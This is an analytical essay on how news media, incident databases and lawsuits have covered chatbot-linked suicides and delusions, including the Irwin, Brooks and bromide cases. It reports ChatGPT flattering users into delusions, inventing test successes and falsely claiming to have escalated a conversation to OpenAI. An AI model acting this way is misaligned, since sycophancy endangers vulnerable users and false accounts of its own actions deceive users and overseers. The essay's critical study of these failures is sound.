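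Several of the 45 articles may repeat the same complaint or follow the same original story, so the number of articles is a poor measure of how many times a reporter looked into a death and concluded that the AI's behaviour was to blame. It is still a reasonable way to describe what the public read.

The sample also covers a short period. The group accepted articles from November 2022 onwards, but all 71 appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, so the first reports of the Raine lawsuit, filed in August 2025, are missing. Google News may partly explain the narrow range of dates. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a different source, partly because such services favour recent articles from popular outlets.

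Suicide appears much less often in a survey from roughly the same months. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts, 95 from people who said a chatbot had harmed their mental health and 90 from relatives, partners or friends. Four described a suicide. Only the second group could report one, so the fairest comparison is between four of their 90 accounts (4%) and 36 of 61 articles (59%). Most of the harms people described involved delusional beliefs, chatbots that seemed to validate them, and intensive use. Neither the survey nor the news coverage can show how common each harm is, because the respondents volunteered and newspapers choose stories that seem important. But someone who knew about chatbot harm only from the news would probably think mainly of suicide and of safeguards that fail when a user mentions it, while many of the survey's respondents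 described something closer to sycophancy.

### Could reporters have known more?

In the reporters' defence, when they wrote "alleged", they accurately told readers that the claim was unproven. The group found only one article that relied mainly on police or medical documents, but hospitals do not normally show journalists confidential medical records. Researchers inside a hospital have better access. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), a team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee reviewed the centre's own electronic records to estimate how many patients were affected and what part chatbots had played in their psychotic episodes.

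Specialists have not settled whether chatbots cause delusions, the question that reporters supposedly got wrong. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused one. It also warns that the psychiatric histories in the literature often come from patients or media accounts. About two-thirds of the articles in Hudon's sample quoted an expert, but an expert who knows these cases mainly from the press may be repeating what other reporters wrote.

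This defence works less well for leaving out alternative causes. Without seeing medical records, a reporter can still write that the family has not discussed the person's health, or that the company disputes its role. The word "alleged" marks a cause as unproven but doesn't show readers what else might have happened. If an article gives only one alleged cause, many people will remember that cause. Headlines may also undo some of the caution. The coders judged 29 of the 71 headlines alarmist and put another eight in a separate category for moral panic.

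Academics can also draw causal conclusions from news stories. Hudon's group says that media reports can't establish causation, but still concludes that chatbots "can become catalysts for psychiatric decompensation" in high-risk people. That may well be true, but a study of newspaper articles can't show it.

### Single causes in stories about suicide

Journalists have long been advised not to attribute a suicide to a single cause. *Preventing suicide* (2023), from the World Health Organization (WHO), gives this advice because suicide always involves several factors and because single-cause stories can be dangerous. A vulnerable reader who shares the circumstance in the story may identify with the person who died, which may strengthen the reader's own suicidal thoughts. If a story presents a chatbot as the only cause, vulnerable readers who regularly confide in one could be at risk in this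 way.

WHO accepts that the reason people give for a suicide may have been a significant factor. Its advice therefore allows reporters to investigate what a chatbot wrote and to report that parents hold the chatbot responsible. Reporters would go against the advice if they wrote that a chatbot drove a boy to suicide, as if it were the only cause.

Samaritans, a charity that runs a helpline in the UK and Ireland, gives similar advice in its *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026). It asks journalists not to speculate about a "trigger", and to be wary of repeating the reasons witnesses suggest at an inquest, a public inquiry into a death. The same caution seems even more appropriate for a legal complaint, which a lawyer writes to show that the defendant is responsible. WHO also warns that grief and hindsight can affect what bereaved relatives remember. The relatives may be right about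 the chatbot, but a reporter should look for evidence that supports their account.

WHO tells the media not to publish suicide notes, final text messages or similar texts, and a person's last conversation with a chatbot closely resembles these. But the log of that conversation may be the only direct evidence of what the chatbot wrote, and reporters need it to explain the mechanism accurately. A reasonable compromise would be for an independent expert to read the whole log and describe how the chatbot's replies changed over time, quoting little from the person who died and nothing about the suicide method.

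Both sets of guidelines ask journalists to tell readers where to find help. Hudon found that 18 of the 71 articles did so, while the other 53 gave no such information or none that was clear. Including this information is simple and requires no knowledge of how chatbots work.

Hudon's group had no comparison sample of suicide stories without a chatbot, so its findings don't show that reporters who cover AI are unusually careless about suicide. *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage* (Levi-Belz and Elyoseph, 2026) describes adherence to WHO's guidelines as inconsistent worldwide.

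### Is news about AI unusually alarmed?

North American outlets published 61 of the 71 articles in the review, and their general reporting habits may explain some of the alarm. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected English-language articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The collection included 8,924 articles mainly about AI and another 4,000 that came up in the same search but were mainly about something else. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated each article's tone and stated its moral, the lesson a reader might draw from it.

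North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from the other regions to carry a cautionary moral, about such things as risk, harm or regulation. But North American outlets were also more negative in general. The researchers estimated that 33% of North American AI articles were negative, against 13–15% elsewhere, and that 41% of North American comparison articles were negative, against 15–25% elsewhere. North American outlets were thus less negative about AI than about the other subjects in the sample. When the researchers adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals fell to 5.0 points.

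That adjustment may remove too much. A story about a death is negative and cautionary because someone died, so adjusting for negativity also removes some of the caution the event deserves. The comparison with other subjects is more persuasive. It suggests that alarm in a headline about a chatbot is weak evidence of a special prejudice against AI. But the data stop in September 2024, before almost all the lawsuits over chatbot harm.

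Allaham and colleagues studied which AI risks the press reported over a similar period, from January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI, from outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The model then sorted the effects into seven categories. The category that best fits most chatbot harm cases, which includes over-reliance, unsafe use and loss of human agency, received the least coverage, appearing in 9.3% of the articles. Among the American articles, 37% covered social, economic or environmental harm, and 31% covered deliberate misuse.

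News priorities also varied by country and by politics. Social, economic and environmental harm appeared in 45% of South African articles but only 25% of Israeli ones. Within the United States, right-leaning outlets mentioned misuse in more of their articles than left-leaning ones did (43% against 36%), and often meant different things by it, such as a government using AI to suppress conservative opinion. Left-leaning outlets' examples of over-reliance included doctors who accept an AI's output without enough scrutiny, while right-leaning outlets' examples were more about AI replacing human relationships and deepening loneliness. These concerns may need different remedies, since more accurate answers might help the doctors but would do little for a teenager who has fallen in love with a chatbot.

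The researchers could download only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they had located, partly because of paywalls, so they probably missed a good deal of investigative journalism. GPT-4o also identified over-reliance and unsafe use less accurately than any other category. But the finding that this category came last is plausible for those years, and it means that most reporters had little earlier coverage of this kind of harm to build on when the lawsuits arrived in 2025.

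*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,254 American news articles about language models in health, published between December 2022 and December 2024. Fewer than 3% explained how the models generate text, for example that they work by probability and have no real understanding of the content. Among YouTube videos, many of which are talks and tutorials, 31% did. A language model labelled the data and sometimes disagreed with human readers, but even if it missed half the explanations in the news, they would still be rare.

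The same journalists often warned about risks. About 79% of the news articles mentioned problems with the quality of information, such as invented facts, and 62% mentioned risks to individuals. Three-quarters told the story through a particular person or event, and about a third put it in a wider social or political context (some did both). A story about one person naturally focuses on what the chatbot wrote to that person, which may be one reason so many of the articles in Hudon's sample looked no further than the AI's behaviour.

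Adding a standard sentence about predicting the next word would do little to explain a harmful reply, because a model generates replies that discourage suicide in the same way as replies that encourage it. To explain why a chatbot encouraged suicide, a reporter would have to find out what was particular to that chatbot and that conversation.

### Words such as "knows" and "decides"

Describing a chatbot in human terms can hide such a gap. If a reporter writes that ChatGPT "knew" a user was suicidal, the word could mean any of three things, each of which would call for a different fix: his earlier messages were in the model's input, a classifier gave them a high score, or an employee read them.

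Researchers disagree about how common humanising language about AI is, partly because they define it differently. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, who teach English at Iowa State University, searched news writing from around the world for mental verbs used with AI. They expected to find a lot of humanising language but did not, according to News From The States. Even "learns" often did not humanise the technology in context.

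Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, used a broader measure and found an increase. They looked for sentences that give AI a role normally held by a person, such as speaker or thinker. They report that expressions like "AI said" and "we asked AI" became markedly more common, almost certainly because of ChatGPT and other popular chatbots. Their method also picks up "learn" as a technical term, which Mackiewicz and Aune might have excluded after reading the sentence.

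A third method relies on pronouns. *AnthroScore* (2024) hides the name of the AI system in a sentence and uses a language model to calculate how probable a human pronoun ("he" or "she") would be in its place, and how probable a non-human one ("it"). The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

A = log(P_human / P_non-human)

A score of zero means the two are equally likely, and a positive score means the sentence treats the system more like a person than a thing. News headlines scored higher on average than the abstracts of research papers. Zhou and colleagues applied the same measure to whole articles about language models in health, and most of the news articles scored below zero. These results are compatible because headlines can score higher than abstracts and still score below zero.

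None of these measures shows whether a sentence misleads anyone. "Say" was among the most typical verbs in the high-scoring headlines, and it is a natural word for a program that produces sentences. The instructions for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) count even "the model answers the question" as human-like, but accept "the model outputs an answer". A reporter who followed that standard would write worse prose without being any more accurate. Verbs that supply a motive or a state of mind, such as "wanted", "decided" and "knew", do deserve suspicion, because they can take the place of an explanation. They don't seem to dominate news about AI in general, but none of these studies looked specifically at stories about suicides and delusions, where reporters may be more tempted to use them.

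*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the worry of some critics that human-like language shifts blame from the company to the machine. In its experiments, participants who saw an AI as a leading cause of harm still tended to hold its developer causally responsible. Adding a developer to the story hardly changed participants' ratings of the AI, but they judged the human user less harshly. Readers of the 45 articles that blamed the AI's behaviour therefore probably did not excuse the company, though most of those articles would have given them little idea of what it should change.

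## Which technical errors recur, and what did the record show?

A reporter who writes that a chatbot "knew" something may only be using a convenient verb. Some stories go further and treat a chatbot's account of its own conduct as evidence. Others have described a chatbot's advice when nobody had the chat log, or reported a change in its behaviour that never happened. The examples here are prominent ones, so they don't show how common such errors are, and the review of 71 articles is a better guide.

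### ChatGPT's "confession"

The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025) describes Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old Wisconsin man on the autism spectrum. Irwin asked ChatGPT to look for flaws in his amateur theory of faster-than-light travel, and it told him the theory was sound. When he asked whether he was unwell, it told him he was not. He went to hospital twice in May 2025 with manic episodes.

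His mother then found hundreds of pages of flattery in his chat log and typed "please self-report what went wrong". ChatGPT replied that it had "failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic or dissociative episode". The Journal wrote that the chatbot "fessed up". *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, an article by Parker Molloy in the newsletter The Present Age, reports that the Journal's notification to subscribers called the reply "a stunning moment of self reflection".

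The headline cites ChatGPT as the source on the third of the four questions, whether the chatbot contributed to the harm. But the Journal had better evidence, since it had reviewed all of Irwin's conversations from 1 May onwards. For example, when he wrote that he hoped he wasn't crazy, ChatGPT replied that crazy people don't stop to ask. Irwin also told the paper that he would have gone to his mother for help if ChatGPT had confirmed his fears. He could be wrong about what he would have done, but he could describe how the replies had affected him.

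Molloy recognised this, writing that the Journal had buried "excellent reporting" under "chatbot fan fiction". Molloy's argument that such language also shields OpenAI from blame is less convincing. The article quoted a former OpenAI adviser, Miles Brundage, who said the company had put releasing new models ahead of fixing sycophancy, and in the experiments described above, people who blamed an AI still tended to blame its developer. One of Molloy's alternative headlines, "OpenAI Knew Its AI Was Dangerous, Kept It Running Anyway", would have overstated what the article had established about the company's knowledge.

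The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, has a copy of the story with no correction. Its own entry, *Incident 1151*, repeats that ChatGPT reportedly "acknowledged" its failure. The Journal's reporters soon turned to stronger evidence. They collected a large set of ChatGPT logs that had become public online and found similar delusions in them, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*. That summary describes the Irwin profile but doesn't mention the confession.

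### Why a chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence

If Irwin's mother typed her question into her son's conversation, the model's input included at least some of what he and ChatGPT had written, so the model could describe the replies as anyone reading the log could. The Journal stressed that she hadn't mentioned her son's condition. But he had already told ChatGPT that his mother thought he was acting crazy, so the model could bring up the subject without her mentioning it.

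The conversation would not have included the reward signals that shaped the model, the scores that any filters gave its replies, or the tests OpenAI ran before release. OpenAI might also have replaced the model that wrote the original replies with a newer version. Training changes the model's internal numbers, but the model may not be able to describe those changes accurately.

The mother's question also assumed that something had gone wrong. A model trained on text that includes apologies and accident reports can write a convincing one whether or not its diagnosis is right.

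The value of a chatbot's confession as evidence depends on how often it would also confess to something it hadn't done. To take invented numbers, suppose ChatGPT confesses 95% of the time when someone asks what went wrong after a harmful conversation, and 90% of the time after a harmless one. By Bayes' theorem, a confession then multiplies the odds that the conversation was harmful by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a reader who had put the probability at 50% should raise it to only about 51%. Researchers could estimate the real rates by asking the same question at the end of many harmless conversations.

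Chatbots also contradict themselves. After the social network X temporarily suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, Grok gave users inconsistent explanations for the suspension. Musk then wrote that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to EPIC's *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*. Chance contributes to such inconsistencies, and Creative Collaboration's *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) notes that a model may describe its own abilities slightly differently each time it receives the same prompt.

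Abdullahi (2025), in *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*, put ChatGPT's confession "I Manipulated. I Lied." at the top of a story about several users, including an accountant named Eugene Torres. ChatGPT had also told Torres that it had tried to "break" 12 other people in the same way and succeeded, but his conversation could not have given it any record of what happened to them.

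Irwin's case shows how a chatbot's confession could also suggest the wrong fix. ChatGPT wrote that it should have regularly reminded him that it was a language model without beliefs, feelings or consciousness. Some legislators have required similar reminders, for reasons discussed below. But Irwin's central false belief was about physics. He could have accepted that ChatGPT had no feelings and still trusted its assessment of his theory, as people trust a calculator. The log points more clearly to sycophancy, which a reminder would not fix.

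### Did Grok apologise?

In January 2026, a similar error led reporters to attribute a promise to a company that had made none. Grok had generated a sexualised image of two young girls and posted it on X on 28 December 2025. Newsweek ran a headline saying that Grok "Apologizes", and CNBC reported that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the problem, according to The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*.

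Grok wrote the apology in response to a user who had asked for one. *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images* points out that another user asked for a "defiant non-apology" and got one. The article also notes that some reports suggested the chatbot was fixing the problem, although neither X nor xAI had confirmed any fix. Reuters asked xAI for comment and received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

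These stories misreported what the company knew and did. Irwin's mother at least got a passable summary of a real log. The Grok stories could have led a parent or a legislator to believe that xAI had admitted the fault and started fixing it. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* says the apology contained no information. That is slightly too harsh, since anyone could check the apology's description of the image against the original post. But its claims about failed safeguards and a review at xAI were worthless without confirmation from the company.

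It can be hard to tell whether a company or its chatbot wrote a statement. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, an apology appeared under its name. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts*, judged it to be an official statement from xAI, not a generated explanation. NBC's headline, "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts", therefore named the wrong speaker, but readers were right to think that the company had responded. Six months later, a similar headline gave readers the false impression that the company had responded.

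Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's “apology”* (2026) correctly reported on 2 January that a user's request had produced the apology and that xAI had remained silent. It also wrote that Grok had "admitted" generating the images, but a reader would still have understood that xAI itself had not spoken. Five days later, Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) criticised the other outlets, naming Reuters, Newsweek, the Daily Beast and CNBC. It is unclear whether any of them issued a correction.

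AI can also attribute made-up quotations to people. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that a journalist who covered AI lost his job earlier that year over AI-generated quotations in a story about a rogue AI agent.

### The bromide poisoning

In August 2025, news outlets reported that a man had poisoned himself after ChatGPT advised him to replace table salt with sodium bromide. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT medical advice linked to rare psychosis case, report says* described him as acting on the chatbot's guidance. Dolan (2025) referred to "ChatGPT's health advice" in the headline of *His psychosis was a mystery*, but wrote more carefully in the text that the man had begun his experiment "after consulting ChatGPT".

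The original source is a report by his doctors, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. After treatment he recovered enough to explain that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had used sodium bromide, which he bought online after consulting ChatGPT.

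The doctors never saw that conversation and wrote that they would never know for certain what output he had received from ChatGPT. They could only estimate from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. They reported that he had read that bromide can replace chloride, though the substitution was likely meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

The headlines therefore stated definitely what the chatbot wrote, though nobody could know. If ChatGPT recommended bromide as a food ingredient, it would need to give more accurate medical answers. If it answered a general chemistry question without asking why the man wanted to know, it would need to ask about the purpose of ambiguous questions. If it gave a warning that he forgot or ignored, the warning would need to be clearer, or perhaps nothing would need to change.

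The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, and the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This result makes the second possibility plausible. But their question, as they describe it, didn't mention food, so the answer doesn't show how ChatGPT would have responded to someone who asked about diet. They also don't say how many times they asked.

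A few outlets conveyed the uncertainty. Newser's *He Went to ChatGPT for Health Advice, Ended Up Psychotic* (2025) said the man was "likely advised" that bromide was an alternative, and BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* reported that the doctors couldn't verify the exchange. The case report fully supports Live Science's headline, *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, because it describes what the man did and makes no claim about ChatGPT's reply.

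The word "psychotic" in a headline about ChatGPT can also mislead, because it may remind readers of the delusion cases. The doctors attributed this patient's psychosis to bromide, and it cleared as the bromide left his body. Reducing sycophancy or limiting the length of conversations might have made no difference to him. The drug-advice story, discussed below with the Illinois ban on AI therapy, involved a simulated user rather than a real person.

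### Did ChatGPT stop giving medical advice?

In November 2025 social media users and some publications reported that OpenAI had banned ChatGPT from giving medical and legal advice. According to *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor*, the betting platform Kalshi posted that ChatGPT "will no longer provide health or legal advice" and later deleted the post. PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* quotes an explanation that the rumour seemed to start with the news outlet Nexta, which had noticed a change in OpenAI's usage policy.

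OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, updated on 29 October, forbid people to use its services to give "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a suitably licensed professional is involved. The rule applies to users, so a lawyer who sells a client ChatGPT's unchecked answer may break it. The rule does not by itself retrain the model, change its hidden instructions or adjust its filters.

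The restriction was also not new. PPC Land describes archived screenshots from March 2025 that show the same limit. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*, OpenAI wrote in its change log that the October update was meant to create a single set of policies for all its products. Karan Singhal, who leads the company's work on health AI, publicly denied that the terms had changed in this respect and said ChatGPT would continue to help people understand health and legal information. OpenAI has an interest in how people see its product, but the archived policy supports his denial that the terms had changed. Reporters could have tested his claim about ChatGPT's behavior by asking it a few medical questions.

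Both versions of the error continued to appear after the denial. On 3 November, Kang (2025) wrote in the Law360 report *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice* that people could not use OpenAI's products to provide "any" legal or medical advice, omitting the exception for professional involvement. Two days later, CLEAR's headline, *OpenAI restricted from providing advice that requires professional licensing*, presented a rule for users as a restriction on OpenAI itself. On 18 December, *ChatGPT Restrictions Explained* (2025), by the law firm KJK, still said that OpenAI had recently tightened its rules.

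This story was wrong about what the chatbot does, and it received the clearest correction of any story here. Besides Singhal's denial and Kalshi's deletion, Fact Crescendo's *ChatGPT Did Not Stop Giving Health or Legal Advice* rated the claim false. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, from another law firm, Baker Donelson, correctly explained that the tools would work as before and that the revisions were an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* also focused on who would be responsible for a bad answer.

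The false version could have led a legislator worried about dangerous medical advice to conclude that OpenAI had already dealt with the problem, when the company had only restated a limit on how customers may use the chatbot's answers. Two months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which it described as supporting medical care without replacing it, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026).

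### The Allan Brooks transcript

The best early reporting on a chatbot's role in a delusion came out a few weeks after the Irwin story. In *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, a New York Times article syndicated by DT Next, Hill and Freedman (2025) investigated the case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the Toronto area. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. The article includes a note on their methods.

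Brooks gave the reporters his entire ChatGPT history. Over 300 hours in 21 days, he had written about 90,000 words and received more than a million in reply. The reporters read hundreds of pages themselves and used AI systems to search and summarise the rest, so they could have missed things. But they could see how the replies changed over time, which a few screenshots would not have shown. For example, Brooks had asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT had reassured him each time.

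They also sent parts of the log to outside experts to assess different aspects of it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, identified the point where ChatGPT turned from accurate answers to flattery, after Brooks made a sceptical remark about how physicists model the world. She attributed the flattery partly to training on people's ratings, and compared chatbots to improvising actors, who build on the scene so far. By midnight on the first day, the scene was about a revolutionary kind of mathematics, and advising Brooks to go to bed would have disrupted it.

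Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined the formulas and the computer programs that were supposed to prove them. He found that ChatGPT was mixing up the technical and looser meanings of the same words. When its real attempts to break encryption made little progress, it invented successes that Brooks didn't have the training to recognise as fake. This failure is separate from flattery, since a less flattering chatbot that still invented test results could also have misled him.

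Hill and Freedman included evidence that complicated the story, which most of the 71 articles in Hudon's review did not. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan saw signs that Brooks was having a manic episode with psychotic features, and considered his cannabis use significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and his therapist did not think he had been psychotic. Jared Moore, who later led the study of 19 chat logs, suggested that the cliffhangers in the replies might come from thrillers in the training data or from optimisation for engagement, and the reporters presented this as speculation. They also printed OpenAI's reply that it wants people to return regularly but not to stay for hours.

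The reporters then gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of the conversation and asked each for the next reply. Wherever in the conversation they started, both models responded much as ChatGPT had. At the point where Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. Yet Gemini had helped Brooks escape the delusion. When he described his discoveries to it in a new conversation, it put the chance that they were real at close to zero.

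The Times concluded that Gemini recognised the delusion because it had not been part of the earlier conversation. That inference is reasonable and fits what OpenAI later acknowledged about long conversations. However, the comparison was not fully controlled, because Brooks's message to Gemini differed from the messages in the test. The reporters also supplied fewer than 20 messages each time, so they showed that a short excerpt was enough for the other models to go along with the delusion, but not what effect 300 hours of conversation would have. Even so, they did more to find out why a chatbot wrote what it did than most news stories do.

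Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later obtained the full transcript and published his own analysis. He recommended that chatbots nudge users to start new conversations, which makes sense if the accumulated history is the problem. But Toner had pointed out that a new ChatGPT conversation may draw on memories of earlier ones.

Adler also found a false statement directly relevant to the Irwin story. After his delusion ended, Brooks told ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and later said it had submitted several critical flags. When Brooks questioned this, it insisted that it had also triggered a flag manually, according to Duck Soup's *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), a blog post that reproduces parts of Adler's analysis.

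ChatGPT had no such ability. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but the claims were so persuasive that he asked the company whether it had added the feature. OpenAI confirmed that it had not, Nolan (2025) reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. In this case, the chatbot's account of its own actions could be checked, and it was false. The Journal had published Irwin's "self-report" less than three months before Adler's analysis appeared, and OpenAI could have told the Journal's reporters that such a report was unreliable.

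The Times article used somewhat loose language. The reporters called the chatbot "Lawrence", as Brooks had, and wrote that it eventually "came clean". Molloy would probably object to that phrase, but the reporters didn't use the chatbot's confession as evidence. They also quoted a message, apparently from a human support agent at OpenAI, who called the episode "a critical failure in the safeguards". That message is much closer to an admission by the company than the chatbot's confession is, though a support agent may know little about the cause.

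Adler applied classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to a sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. The classifiers rated more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, Futurism reported. Adler ran them months after the conversation ended, so his result doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI had detected the problem at the time, but it is good evidence that the company could have.

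## How does the coverage compare with lawsuits and incident databases?

By mid-November 2025, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks were both suing OpenAI. Newspapers had already reported their stories, and Irwin's also has an entry in the AI Incident Database. A newspaper story, a database entry and a lawsuit about the same case may not be independent sources, because the database's editors worked from the newspaper story and a plaintiff's lawyers often start from the same chat log that the reporters read. To judge whether a database entry or a lawsuit confirms a news story, we need to know where each got its information.

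### How an event gets into a database

The AI Incident Database invites people to submit an event even if they doubt it qualifies, and an editor then decides whether to include it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, actual or narrowly avoided harm, and at least one source, such as a news story, that supports the essentials.

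Editors prefer a public document that directly establishes the event, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's own disclosure, followed by independent reporting. If two sources are about equally good, they start from the earliest one without a paywall. This ranking works well for a car recall but less well for a suicide linked to a chatbot, where the first court filing is usually a complaint, which establishes only that someone has sued and what they claim.

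An editor decides whether the AI played a causal part by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. This is easy to answer when a robot arm hits a worker, but it is the hardest question in a suicide case, and the editor usually has to answer it without medical records or the full chat log. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the database records public allegations without judging every claim, and that calling a system "implicated" doesn't mean anyone has proved a technical defect. An entry therefore shows that an editor found an allegation specific and plausible enough to record.

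Under the rules on wording, editors should write "allegedly" or "reportedly" while a lawsuit is pending and after a settlement without an admission. An entry on Sewell Setzer's death should therefore still describe Character.AI's role as alleged. If later reporting undermines the basis of an entry, editors should revise, reclassify or remove it. But they don't investigate events themselves, so an error can remain until somebody publishes a correction. This may be why the entry on Irwin still repeats the claim that ChatGPT "acknowledged" its failure.

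Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed a separate scheme for classifying the harms and technologies in the database. Two annotators classify each incident independently, others review their work, and random checks follow before publication, according to the AI Incident Database. This process guards against careless labelling but offers less protection against mistakes in the original story, since two annotators who read the same inaccurate article can agree on the wrong classification.

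The AI Incident Database has relied on press coverage from the start. According to its own history, the people who built it ran Google searches and read the promising links on the first three pages of results. Other databases collect incidents in similar ways. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* lists five databases, including the AIAAIC repository (for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. CSET says such databases in general rely mainly on citizens' reports and on volunteers who enter the data.

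AIAAIC's contributors write up cases largely from press coverage. The OECD automates more of the process, using software to collect news articles and language models to identify and classify the incidents. The MIT incident tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type of risk and cause.

An error in a news story can therefore spread widely without anyone rechecking it. If a tracker assigns a cause based on the Irwin entry, a legislator may see several sources that agree, even though the only evidence for ChatGPT's supposed admission is one reply it generated.

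Databases do improve on the press in one way, by grouping reports of the same incident. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to add every later article, lawsuit and official response to the existing entry, so a death should count once no matter how many newspapers cover it, unlike in most of Hudon's figures.

### Can the databases count chatbot harms?

Incident databases can't reliably show how many harms chatbots have caused. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents, and Irwin's entry in the database is number 1151. But these figures cover AI of every kind, including car accidents and discriminatory algorithms. Narrowing the search to ChatGPT would still mix very different events, because the database's rules also count it as an incident when a lawyer files a chatbot's invented citations in court.

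Even a clean list of suicides and delusions linked to chatbots wouldn't give a rate of harm. The number of entries for a chatbot depends on three things:

N = U × r × p

The number of entries a chatbot has in an incident database depends on how many people use it, what share of them come to harm, and how likely each harm is to reach the database. In an invented example, one chatbot has 800 million users and 40 entries, and another has 20 million users and four entries. The first has ten times as many entries, but the second has four times as many per user. If a harm involving the first is also five times as likely to reach the database, the second harms users at 20 times the rate of the first. Nobody knows how likely a harm is to reach the database for any real chatbot. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language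 stories, and they warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates.

Companies also change products without renaming them. OpenAI ran several versions of GPT-4o in the spring of 2025, so two entries about "ChatGPT" from that period may concern models with different faults.

Paeth and colleagues conclude that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable in incident reporting. This is a candid judgement from people who know the collection well, as two of them, Atherton and McGregor, also wrote the database's guide. But their study was about the problems of indexing incidents, not about checking entries against medical or court records. The database has about four reports per incident on average, so editors often have more than one account to compare, though several of those accounts may come from the same complaint.

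### What a complaint can prove

A complaint is good evidence of what a plaintiff claims, but its value as evidence of what happened depends on whether the plaintiff could know it. The *First Amended Complaint* is the revised version of the Raines' suit, drafted by their law firm, Edelson PC. In it, the parents claim personal knowledge only of themselves and their own actions. They make every other allegation, including everything about how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a person believes without knowing it first-hand.

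The quotations from Adam Raine's chat log are stronger evidence than the lawyers' explanations of them, because anyone with the log can check the quotations. In one early exchange, he wrote that his dog and his grandmother had died and that he felt nothing. ChatGPT replied that numbness after a loss can be the brain's way of protecting itself, and offered to talk or to help him think of ways to remember them. The lawyers present this reply as ChatGPT's programming drawing him in. That may be right, but a kind relative could have written the same thing, so the words alone don't show that OpenAI trained the model to prolong the conversation.

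Lawyers also have to describe a mechanism that the law can act on. In their claim of defective design, the Raines' lawyers blame five features of GPT-4o: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, encouragement to keep talking, and round-the-clock availability.

Other plaintiffs use different legal theories. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes that four suits accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and that one of them also alleges manslaughter. The parents in the epilepsy case allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360. These theories may determine who pays damages, but they don't explain why a model wrote a particular reply.

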